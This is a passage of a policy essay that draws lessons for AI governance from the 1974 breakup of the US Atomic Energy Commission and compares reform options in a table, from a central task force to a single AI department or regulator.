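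President Gerald Ford signed the law splitting the commission on 11 October 1974, and its successors opened 100 days later (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, while research and weapons went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the new Energy Department in 1977. The regulator could open quickly because it inherited a trained staff, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build an AI regulator around a testing institute.

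The obvious lesson for AI is to keep promotion and safety in separate bodies. A department that had to attract investment, spread AI through public services and decide whether to halt a profitable model would have the same conflict as the commission. Kanishka Narayan's two posts already create a milder version of it. Sanders and Casar's department would mostly avoid the conflict because its main job would be to police developers.

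Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, is much less favourable to the split. It suggests that the 1974 law probably did more than any other to slow nuclear power, and regrets that Congress lost expert staff when it disbanded the joint committee. The timing fits, but the industry also faced rising costs, slower growth in electricity demand and, in 1979, the accident at Three Mile Island. Still, the worry that a safety regulator will be too cautious is fair, because people blame it for accidents but seldom notice the benefits lost when it delays a technology.

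The joint committee gave Congress the single overseer that Homeland Security never had, but it became a strong champion of nuclear power. A single AI committee could likewise become a champion of AI, especially if its members came mostly from places where AI companies invest. Term limits for members would make that less likely.

The comparison with AI fails mainly because governments have less control over the technology. The Atomic Energy Commission ran its own laboratories and controlled access to nuclear material, so nobody could operate a commercial reactor without its permission. Private companies own frontier models, and neither the American nor the British government has a licensing power that it could apply too leniently. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can also copy them, whereas a reactor stays where it is built. Congress took 20 years to separate the commission's two jobs,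 and that would be far too long to leave the same mistake uncorrected in AI.

### The options compared

A British prime minister can create a department without asking Parliament first, while an American president needs an act of Congress. The order that usually follows in Britain takes effect unless MPs object, according to the Institute for Government.

The times below are rough estimates of how long a reform would take to work once the leader or legislature had agreed to it. They are based on the British mergers and on the AI Act, which gave the EU enforcement powers over models about two years after the law was adopted. Getting Congress to agree could take much longer than any of these times.

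| Reform | Powers moved | Law needed | Time to work | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central minister, council or task force | Usually none | None, unless it needs lasting powers over budgets | Weeks | Influence fades when the leader loses interest |
| Named lead body | The final say on certain decisions, from other departments | An order or letter; a statute to remove an independent regulator's veto | Weeks or months | The lead body still lacks a power it needs |
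| New powers for an existing body | New powers over developers, from the legislature | A statute | One to two years | The body's older work comes first |
| Small central regulator for frontier models | New powers over developers; sector regulators keep theirs | A statute | About two years, or less if it starts with a testing institute's staff | Boundary disputes and too few specialists |
| One independent AI regulator | New powers over developers, and possibly AI powers from sector regulators | A statute; in the US the president could probably still dismiss its heads | Two to three years | Capture, and less knowledge of each sector |
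| One AI department | Strategy, testing and government use of AI, from several departments | In the UK, usually an order that MPs can reject; in the US, a statute | About two years | Disruption, and one minister in charge of both promotion and safety |
| One AI committee in each chamber of Congress | Oversight, from existing committees | A change to each chamber's rules | Weeks, at the start of a new Congress | Other committees keep their claims |
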